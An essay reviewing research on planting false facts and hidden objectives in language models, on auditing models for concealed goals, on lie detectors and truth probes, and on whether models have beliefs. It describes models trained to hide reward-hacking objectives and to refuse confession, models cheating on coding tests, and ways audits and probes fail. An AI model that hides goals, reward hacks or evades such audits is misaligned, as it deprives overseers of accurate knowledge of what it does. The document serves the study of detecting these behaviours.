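In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts varied in plausibility. A false report about an event after the model's training data ended contradicted nothing the model had learned, while the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law contradicted basic physics. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs about a world in which it was true, because a single sentence would have left too much open, such as whether a year would still have the same length under the new law of gravity.

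The researchers compared three ways of planting a false fact. The first and simplest was a system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. Another language model wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the one that worked best. The second, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F as the best temperature for baking cakes. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model wrote 40,000 documents that took the false fact for granted, including news articles and textbook pages, and the researchers trained Llama to predict the text of these documents and of an equal number of ordinary web pages.

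### Three tests of depth

To measure how deeply a model believed a planted fact, Slocum and colleagues first checked whether it used the fact when the prompt didn't mention it. For example, they asked the model given the false baking temperature to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

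The second test was whether the model kept the fact under pressure. In one version, the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second language model argued against the fact for four turns. For the third test, they trained a linear probe on ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the planted fact and the truth it had replaced.

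| Method of planting | Use in distant contexts | Resistance to challenge | Verdict of an ordinary truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive prompt | Good | Poor | Mostly accepts the false fact |
| Direct editing of weights | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Training on documents | Good | Good | Mostly accepts the false fact |

Even training on documents worked less well for blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. More plausible facts were hard to remove. The researchers planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and told it to examine them critically. It was about as likely to keep them after long reasoning as after short.

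They also made the internal test stricter. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained probes on 59 of these 60 topics, this time labelling the planted falsehoods as false, and tested them on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model therefore seems to represent most planted falsehoods differently from truths, though the difference may not be disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected a trace of that style. Planting true facts in the same way only partly controls for this.

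A model can also recall a planted fact without using it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, describe this as one of the biggest obstacles in their work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Their models answered direct questions correctly, but the planted information often had no effect on the models' reasoning or actions in later tasks. Writing documents about situations close to the task helped, as did putting the task's own prompts in front of the training documents. These remedies make the first test easier to pass, because the context is no longer distant from the training.

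*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapts these tests to a planted belief about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. It also tests whether the model judges examples of reward hacking more favourably. This is useful because a belief that some conduct is acceptable should affect how one judges examples of it, as well as what one says about it in general.

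### Planting a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether investigators could find a goal planted in a model. They gave the model the objective of reward hacking, then trained it to conceal this. Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. In one technique from the study, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. This can expose information that the model has learned to hide only when it answers as the assistant.

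The contest showed that an audit can succeed, but it could not measure how often audits fail, because it used only one model and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and replaced the human teams with an AI agent. The behaviours included a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and an effort to make users emotionally attached. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have each behaviour, some on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods.

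The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
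| A helper sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper chooses the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The planting method mattered about as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of audits of the easiest group of models, which the researchers had trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2 percent of audits of the hardest group, which they had trained on demonstrations and given the stronger training against confession. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with the easiest group, but on average they made the agent less successful with models that had received the stronger training.

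Steering models towards honesty hindered the agent because they often admitted to faults they did not have, which led it to investigate the wrong things. In other cases the agent had the right evidence but failed to interpret it. For example, one model cheated on programming tasks by writing code designed only to pass the tests. A tool that breaks activations down into recognisable features showed the agent features for the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

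These failure rates, which the contest between teams could not provide, only measure how often the agent misses a planted behaviour. The agent knew that each model had one and was allowed ten guesses. A developer auditing a new model doesn't know whether it has a hidden behaviour, so they would also need to know how often the agent reports one in a model that has none.

It is also unclear whether all 56 models have goals. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that the planting had worked by checking that each model showed its behaviour in tests. But a model that flatters everyone may be trying to please them, or may have a habit of writing compliments, as the CoinRun agent may have had a habit of running right. The models were also trained to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, so any goal might belong to that character rather than to the model. The one piece of evidence for more than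 habit is that the models often confessed before they were trained not to. This evidence is weak for models that had read descriptions of PRISM-4's behaviour, which they could simply repeat, but more persuasive for models that had seen only demonstrations.

### A falsehood that the model may or may not believe

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that planting a goal or belief in a model does not remove the need to find out what the model believes. They want to evaluate detectors of strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. To label a conversation as deceptive, researchers must know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve. If they learn this from the same kind of test they are evaluating, they have assumed that the test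 works.

Suppose researchers train a model to answer "450°F" whenever someone asks how hot an oven should be for a cake. They collect 100 of these answers, label them all as lies, and run a lie detector, which flags 40. If the model still believes that 350°F is right, the detector has missed 60 lies. If the training changed what the model believes, all 40 flags are false alarms. The researchers cannot tell which happened until they know whether the model believes its answer. They could check with a truth probe, but if the lie detector is itself a truth probe, the check would not be independent.

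Smith and colleagues had hoped to avoid this problem by fine-tuning a belief into a model and then taking the belief as given. They concluded that researchers still have to check whether the fine-tuning worked, using much the same methods as for an unaltered model. Checking is harder if the model also learns to hide the belief, because asking about it no longer works. Smith and colleagues suggest planting beliefs that affect more than what the model says. For example, other researchers trained a model to believe that its user was a particular gender and not to reveal this, but the belief still influenced its behaviour.

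*Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to say in general whether a model believes something, and adopts working criteria that take account of the model's training, including any training researchers used to plant beliefs in it. These criteria give clear labels, but if they treat training on a claim as enough to establish belief, they assume that the planting succeeded. *Did you lie?* (2026) argues that earlier models trained to lie may not have been lying, and uses 13 new ones whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. Four lie detectors did better on more capable models when the models were merely instructed to lie, but their performance transferred poorly to the 13 new models. Written reasoning is a good source of labels for current models, but Smith and colleagues warn that a detector checked only against it may have learned to recognise only the deception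 that a model puts into words.

The circularity is less serious when the evidence for the label is of a different kind from the test being evaluated. If a model estimates bakery budgets as though ovens ran at 450°F, designs oven software to match and maintains the claim when challenged, researchers have reasons to attribute the belief that don't depend on a probe, and can use the model to evaluate one. Their conclusion about the probe is only as strong as this behavioural evidence, so it matters which of Slocum's tests can distinguish a belief from a learned answer.

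### Believing a claim and having learned to say it

A model that uses a false fact in distant contexts has learned more than a stock answer. If it had only learned to reply "450°F" to questions about cakes, it would not be expected to change its estimate of how long ovens last. But it may still be going along with the claim consistently, as an actor does in an improvised scene, rather than believing it. The persuasive prompts show this, because the prompted models used the false facts widely but often dropped them when challenged.

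The challenge test is better at detecting this kind of pretence because it gives the model an opportunity to stop. Smith and colleagues found a similar difference using only prompts. When a prompt gave Google's Gemini model an implausible role, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. But when a prompt stated that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. They think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself, at least in that conversation. A planted belief may likewise belong only to one instance of a model, and this could be true of some of the prompted facts that Slocum's truth probe classified as true.

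Resistance to challenge is also an imperfect measure of belief. A reasonable person who learns that someone has recently tampered with her memory should become less sure of what she remembers, and a good argument may change her mind. A model that never gives way may only have learned not to change its answers. The most informative comparison would be with true facts that are similarly obscure. If the model abandons those as often as the planted fact under the same pressure, giving way is no sign that it disbelieved the planted fact.

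Researchers can also weaken a test by training models to pass it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each with the relevant fact in the tag, and tested it on new facts. For example, a model told that Canada's capital was New York City, in the Himalayas, might be asked to estimate the capital's elevation. They counted a response as showing belief if the model used the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions, the share of such responses rose from 9 percent in the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts.

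They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. This raised the belief rate further on some tests, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact more strongly. The same ambiguity applies to any model that has learned to pass a behavioural test.

For this reason, they added an internal test that they had not used in training. They translated activations from the middle of the network into the words those activations corresponded to, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false fact, but much less often in a model trained on documents about that fact. They still appeared when the trained model processed other falsehoods. In the model trained with the tag, they were about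 as rare for a false fact in the tag as for a true one.

This result makes it less likely that the model privately rejected what it said. But the same result could also occur if the model had stopped comparing the tag's contents with what it knew. The model was also more likely to give up the fact under pressure than one trained on documents about that fact alone. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that the model holds beliefs about its own situation, such as whether it is being tested, because their evidence for those beliefs is only behavioural.

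Of Slocum's three tests, only the internal one could expose a model that plays along perfectly, but an ordinary truth probe may be too easy to pass. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) evaluated eight existing lie-detection probes, many of which failed when a model played someone with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many tracked whether the model was complying with its instructions or how likely its response was, both of which tend to accompany truth in the data used to train probes. Planting a false fact with a persuasive prompt makes the false answer the compliant one, and planting it by training on documents makes it the likely one. A probe with the same weakness would therefore accept a planted fact whether or not the model believed it.

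None of the three tests separates belief from a learned answer in every case. If a model uses a claim in distant contexts, its answers are not just a habit tied to particular questions. If it keeps the claim when invited to drop it, that rules out most cases of playing along. Together, these results make belief a good explanation of how models treat the plausible facts that Slocum and colleagues planted by training on documents, at least for an interpretationist. A representationalist would give more weight to the stricter probe, which provides good evidence of belief only for some of the most plausible facts.

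### Whether planted states resemble ordinary ones

A test that works on planted models may fail on ordinary ones if planting leaves its own traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such traces when they examined 33 planted models. They ran 10,000 texts unrelated to the planted material through each model and its version from before planting, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. This difference still revealed the planted material. In a model trained on false facts about baking, it pointed to words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered the model with this difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about baking.

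An AI agent with access to these differences was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times as good at identifying specific details. An investigator who succeeded this way would have found evidence of recent, repetitive training, which might be missing if a model had acquired the same belief gradually from many unrelated sources. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their planted models may be easier to audit for this reason.

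The traces probably come from how uniform the training material is. Højmark and Scheurer at one point found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic documents. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training mostly removed the traces, but sometimes made the model learn the planted material less well. Højmark and Scheurer left ordinary web text out of some experiments, partly because they wanted their models to use the planted facts more readily. Researchers may therefore have to choose between a planted belief that strongly affects behaviour and one that resembles a belief from ordinary training.

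Planting a belief can also damage a model's other beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things such as Hogwarts and an invented river were real or fictional. Models given document training for a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained on many facts with the tag mostly kept this ability. If a model accepts a false baking temperature because it has become more likely to accept any claim, it will pass the test of distant use without having acquired an ordinary belief about cakes. Testing unrelated falsehoods too would reveal this.

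Models with planted goals or beliefs are therefore more useful for finding faults in a test than for certifying it. If a method misses an objective that researchers trained into a model with thousands of examples, they have little reason to trust it to find one that arose unnoticed. A method that does find the planted objective may have detected only traces of the planting. Researchers could reduce this doubt by also testing their methods on mistakes that models picked up in ordinary training, such as popular misconceptions. These carry no such traces, but researchers would again have to establish from the model's behaviour that it holds them.

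## What a positive result leaves unanswered

Suppose a single number predicts a language model's decisions about a case, and editing the model's activations changes those decisions as expected. The model has then passed both behavioural and internal tests, but researchers could still disagree about which beliefs and goals to attribute, what to attribute them to, and whether passing the tests is enough to count as having any.

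### Two explanations of the same choice

Suppose an AI coding assistant must submit one of two patches to a faulty program, one that repairs the program and one that breaks it completely. If it submits patch 1, it may want the program to work and believe that patch 1 repairs it, or it may want the program to fail and believe that patch 1 breaks it, and both explanations predict the same choice.

Bringing in degrees of belief does not help. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant gives to patch 1 being the good one. Let *w* be the value it places on a working program, where a broken program has a value of 0, so *w* is negative for a saboteur. The expected value of submitting patch 1 is *pw*, and the expected value of submitting patch 2 is (1 − *p*)*w*. The difference is:

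*pw* − (1 − *p*)*w* = (2*p* − 1)*w*

The difference is 0.8 for a helpful assistant with a *p* of 0.9 and a *w* of 1, and also for a saboteur with a *p* of 0.1 and a *w* of −1. If the assistant's chance of choosing each patch depends only on this difference, we cannot tell from its choices whether it is helpful or a saboteur, however many choices we observe. We also cannot tell how confident a helpful assistant is, because a *p* of 0.7 and a *w* of 2 give 0.8 as well.

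The difficulty is that belief and desire depend on each other. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom to desire something is to tend to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something, on his account, is to tend to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. An investigator therefore has to know one independently to work out the other. Smolin and Wilder set the desires by telling their models how bad each mistake would be, which works only if a model adopts those values as its own.

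New information can also separate the two explanations. Suppose the assistant sees the result of a reliable test of patch 1 before it chooses:

| Test result | Wants the program to work | Wants the program to fail |
|---|---|---|
| No test | Patch 1 | Patch 1 |
| Patch 1 passes | Patch 1 | Patch 2 |
| Patch 1 fails | Patch 2 | Patch 1 |

Either result would tell the first two explanations apart. But a third explanation is that the assistant wants the program to fail and mistakenly thinks "pass" means that a patch is bad. This assistant would make the same choices as the helpful one in every row. An investigator could ask it to explain the test report, but a defender of the third explanation could account for the answer by adding another mistaken belief. Interpretationists rule out such explanations by assuming that a system is mostly right about simple matters and by preferring simpler sets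 of beliefs. These assumptions are sensible, but the assistant's choices do not establish them.

Looking inside the network can help. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) compares two versions of the problem from the 1970s. Donald Davidson's interpreter had to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, while David Lewis's knew every physical fact about the person. Chalmers notes that how a system uses an internal state often leaves open what the state represents, so many philosophers also consider what it correlates with. In the patch example, researchers could look for activations that are high when a patch works and low when it doesn't, across many programs. They could use these activations to identify the likely belief without first assuming anything about the goal. If the assistant regularly submits the patches for which the activations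 are high, it is probably trying to make programs work.

Uncertainty about which goals and beliefs produce the assistant's behavior doesn't matter for predicting what it will do in the same circumstances, but it matters a great deal to a developer who plans to give the assistant better information. If the assistant is trying to cause harm and does useful work only because its beliefs are false, correcting those beliefs would make it dangerous.

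### What has the belief

Researchers who have identified a belief may still not know which entity holds it. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare this proposal with several others in *Where is the Mind?*, including two of their own that involve personas, the characters a model adopts.

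| Candidate | It remains the same believer while | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights stay the same | Its behaviour varies too much between conversations |
| Physical instance | The same hardware runs the model | Conversations move between machines |
| Virtual instance | One model continues one conversation | Its character can change suddenly |
| Thread | The conversation continues, even with a new model | A new model has to rebuild every internal state |
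| Persona | The same character is active | Many characters may be too fleeting |

The hardware is a poor candidate because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart. Computers around the world maintain the cart, but customers can still rely on it as a single thing.

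There is also an argument against choosing the model as the thing that has beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's view that someone has a belief only if they can change it in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so nothing a user says can change what they store. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that language models do learn within a conversation, for example from corrections. An instance could therefore have beliefs, but if Helton is right, the information in the weights does not count as belief, however accurate it is.

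Chalmers prefers the thread to the virtual instance because some chatbots switch between models mid-conversation, and he wants the user to be talking to the same thing throughout. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a network processes text, it stores numbers for each token that it can use when processing later ones. By their count, when Llama 3 70B makes a prediction at the 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate connections to earlier tokens. Some of these connections seem to carry plans. When researchers asked Claude to continue a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, activations for "rabbit" appeared before it had begun the next line. If a different model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the text but not the plan, and might rhyme with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that switches models probably contains two minds, one after the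 other.

When the same model moves to a new server, it usually has to recalculate the stored numbers from the transcript. The results are almost identical, so Beckmann and Butlin think it can still count as a single instance. They acknowledge that their argument against the thread is persuasive for representationalists. An interpretationist would ask whether one set of beliefs and goals predicts the replies both before and after a switch between models, and it might if the models are similar.

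Murray Shanahan describes language models as role-playing a wide range of characters. One might conclude that neither the model nor its characters have beliefs, since an actor playing a conspiracy theorist doesn't believe in the conspiracy. The characters would be too short-lived to have beliefs, and the model would be too unlike a person. Beckmann and Butlin think recent experiments weaken this conclusion, because some characters turn out to be stable and to have an identifiable basis in the model's activations. For example, researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o only to write insecure code found that it also expressed hostility to humans and gave violent advice on unrelated subjects. Other researchers found that such training shifts a model's activations along a direction associated with an "evil" character, and that steering them in the opposite direction suppresses the behaviour.

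Lu and colleagues had three models answer questions as 275 characters, including a librarian and a ghost, and averaged each model's activations for each character. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation between characters. The other two models needed 8 and 19. In all three, the main direction ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to more fantastical ones. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for characters with a stable profile that recurs. They suggest that whatever holds the beliefs might be a persona within one conversation, or a persona across all the conversations in which a given model adopts it.

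This possibility affects how to interpret a probe's readings. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the model acts as the usual assistant, the reading is high for creative writing and low for writing a phishing email. When it adopts the evil persona, the reading for phishing is high. They report a similar finding for a direction that separates true claims from false ones. A truth probe may therefore show what the current character takes to be true. If so, the model may have no beliefs apart from those of the character it is playing.

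Experiments can show what a belief depends on. If a model makes the same claim in every new conversation, the claim probably depends on the weights. If the claim disappears when the conversation ends, it depends on the context, and if it changes when the model switches characters, it depends on the persona. Often the answer will be mixed, since instances of one model seem to start with similar views and diverge as they reason. But what a belief depends on isn't necessarily what has the belief, just as a person's beliefs depend on her genes and the newspapers she reads, which have no beliefs themselves.

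A user who wants to know whether a chatbot lied to her usually needs to ask only about her own conversation. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about many conversations and personas, because an audit of the helpful assistant may miss a character that appears only after further training. Whether goals and beliefs belong to the model, the persona or the instance also matters to people who think AI systems might have interests. If they belong to the instance, one model could give rise to millions of sets of interests, many lasting only a few minutes.

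### A table that answers perfectly

Ned Block imagined a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. It is the clearest example of how interpretationists and representationalists disagree about what is sufficient for belief. As Goldstein and Levinstein read them, interpretationists do not require any particular kind of internal state, so on their view a table that conversed exactly as a thoughtful person does would have beliefs.

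A representationalist would deny this. One row of the table might give "Paris" as the capital of France, and another might give "Paris" as the home of the French parliament, but the rows are not connected, so changing the first to "Lyon" would leave the second unchanged. The table therefore has no single state that represents where the capital is and guides the replies that depend on it.

Nobody could build such a table, because it would need an entry for every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A network with billions of weights has to reuse calculations across inputs, but parts of it may still resemble the table. Chalmers describes an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also advised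 people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so a single edit had changed several replies. But when the researchers gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edited information was more integrated than an entry in the table would be, but less than we would expect of a person's belief.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They survey the main philosophical theories of representation, which require, for example, that internal states carry information, affect behaviour or mirror the structure of what they represent. They find good evidence that language models meet the requirements of each theory. They also argue against the idea that the models only memorise. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on Othello games but left out all games that began with a particular one of the four possible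 opening moves. The network played the omitted games just as well as the others.

They are less sure that language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They cite coding agents as evidence in favour, because these agents divide a task into parts, write a plan and change it when it fails. But an agent's goals come from the user's instructions, it begins each session without memories of earlier ones, and its behaviour can depend on how someone words a request. The first two objections are not very strong, since employees also pursue goals that others set for them, and a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs. Sensitivity to wording is more serious, because goals that change with every rephrasing explain little about what an agent does.

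Whether a system works like a table makes no difference to someone who only wants good answers, but it matters to anyone who has tested a sample of questions and wants to know about the rest, because one row of a table is no evidence about the next. It may also matter morally. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that on one important account of harm, a being can be harmed if its desires can be frustrated. Interpretationists and representationalists could then disagree about whether the table can be harmed.

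### Reading beliefs and goals from the network

Chalmers has proposed a research programme, called propositional interpretability, that would give representationalists much of what they want. It aims to describe a network in terms of its attitudes, such as belief and desire, to propositions, such as the claim that it is hot outside. The long-term goal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, an 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

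Such a log would have to record whole claims. If a network's concepts of killing and of humans are both active, it might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log would also have to record the system's attitude toward each claim, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants a war.

Chalmers concludes that none of the current methods can produce a thought log:

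- Methods that locate and edit a stored fact, as with the Eiffel Tower, work on one claim at a time and have so far dealt only with beliefs.
- Training a probe requires researchers to know which claims are true, and it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals.
- Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many possible features, can find features nobody was looking for. One of them had 34 million units, of which about 100 were active at a time. But they mostly find concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and seldom whole claims.
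- A model's written reasoning already consists of sentences, but it is often incomplete or misleading about what happens inside.

Tsvetkov's *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* raises three difficulties for the programme. First, a probe may combine information into a claim that the network never forms. In the Othello experiment, the network might store a square's location and a piece's colour separately, and the probe might combine them. Similarly, a network that represents "three", "two" and "greater than" need not represent that three is greater than two. Second, researchers have no reliable way to match internal states to particular attitudes. Third, there may be so many possible interpretations in terms of beliefs and desires that choosing one explains little.

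The first difficulty is probably the easiest to overcome. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues, who found activations that link a name to a country and used them to read off claims such as "Greg lives in Italy". The successful edits to single squares in the Othello network also suggest that something in the network connects colours to squares. That connection may be more like a map than a sentence, but Chalmers's programme allows for maps.

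The third difficulty depends partly on how much one tries to record. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgements, or only the most significant attitudes. This shortens the list but does not help when two quite different lists fit the network equally well.

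*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that internal methods are too fragile to identify mental states unless researchers ground them in behaviour across many contexts. In the Othello network, for example, the results change considerably depending on whether researchers look for black and white pieces or for the current player's pieces and the opponent's.

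Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. To accept a claim, in the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, is to treat it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A builder who is fairly sure that an old beam is sound may plan the work as if it were weak, but would still bet one pound that it will hold. What people accept depends on the stakes, while what they believe should depend on the evidence and stay the same across contexts. An internal state that guides behaviour, fits with other states and covers many subjects could be a belief or an acceptance, and Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can distinguish the two.

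They would vary a model's instructions, tools and conversation history, and study how it behaves. They compare this with research on electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Biologists had studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey affect only a small part of the field. When they applied similarly localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

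Friedman and Duede are right that a probe reading from one context cannot separate belief from acceptance. But researchers can use the probe in more than one context. They could make the consequences of a mistake more serious while leaving the evidence unchanged, and read the same activations each time. If the mark for "the beam is weak" appears only when the consequences are serious, it probably reflects acceptance. Friedman and Duede think internal research is worth doing but is the smaller part of the work. Goldstein and Levinstein expect more from it, because researchers have complete access to a network's internal states and much less behavioural evidence than they have for people.

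Whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it matters most when the stakes change. A medical chatbot might treat a drug as dangerous in every test because its instructions call for caution, then recommend it when a user says doing nothing would be worse. A chatbot that believed the drug was dangerous could still recommend it, but should also warn the user.

### Doing without the words

Some people would avoid these disputes by changing the vocabulary. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like descriptions of language models are common and becoming more so. They accept that the assumptions behind this language are often useful, but argue that the language can restrict research. For example, it may lead people to assume that a model must reason in ordinary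 language, or that tests designed for humans are right for models.

*Not a Goal. A Goal-like behavior*, an online post, recommends adding "-like" to words such as "goal" and "deception". Saying that a model shows "goal-like behaviour" or "deception-like behaviour" describes its output without implying that it has intentions. The post accepts that a goal and goal-like behaviour have nearly the same effects, and says that safety work should concentrate on those effects.

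A commenter asked when one may drop the suffix "-like", arguing that nobody says a bomb exhibited "explosion-like behavior", and that if a chatbot misleads a user, it is odd to say that the user was really deceived but the chatbot only did something similar to deceiving. The post's author replied that the suffix should stay until someone proves that the system has the capacity the plain word implies. For deception, this means being able to represent both a truth and a falsehood and intentionally choose the falsehood. Another commenter thought that current models already meet this condition. The author disagreed, and described the boundary as deliberately vague and hard to cross.

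The exchange shows why it is hard to do without the concepts of belief and intention. Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a shop is open when it is closed. The chatbot may have outdated information, or it may have the right information and be trying to send the user on a wasted trip. The sentence and its immediate effect are the same either way, but only the second case is deception as people normally understand it. Labelling strategic deception, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda define it, also requires knowing what the model believes and is trying to achieve. If "deception-like" covers both cases, it includes honest mistakes, and if it covers only the second, someone still has to find out whether the chatbot had a belief-like state about the shop and a goal-like state about the user.

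Chalmers's terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire" are more modest. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it has a real one. This sets aside the dispute over the lookup table, which has quasi-beliefs by definition, but the other problems remain. It may still be unclear whether the coding assistant quasi-wants the program to work or to fail, and whether a quasi-belief belongs to an instance, a thread or a persona. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, avoids literal claims in another way, by treating talk about what chatbots mean as a kind of make-believe. An investigator would then have to work out which story fits the chatbot best.

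*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends using the ordinary words "belief" and "desire" for language models. It argues that people's habit of attributing these states to the models gives some support for doing so, provided that the states do not require anything as demanding as consciousness. Further evidence could overturn that support. On this view, sceptics must also give reasons, and cannot assume that adding a suffix to the ordinary words is the neutral choice.

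In most engineering, the choice of words matters little as long as everyone knows which test a term refers to. A developer can reduce "goal-like behaviour" without deciding whether it comes from a goal. The new terms are less useful to a court deciding whether a company's chatbot lied to a customer, or to someone asking whether a system has desires that could be frustrated. Both questions are about belief and desire in the ordinary sense, so any answer that mentions only quasi-beliefs is open to Strawson's complaint that it changes the subject.
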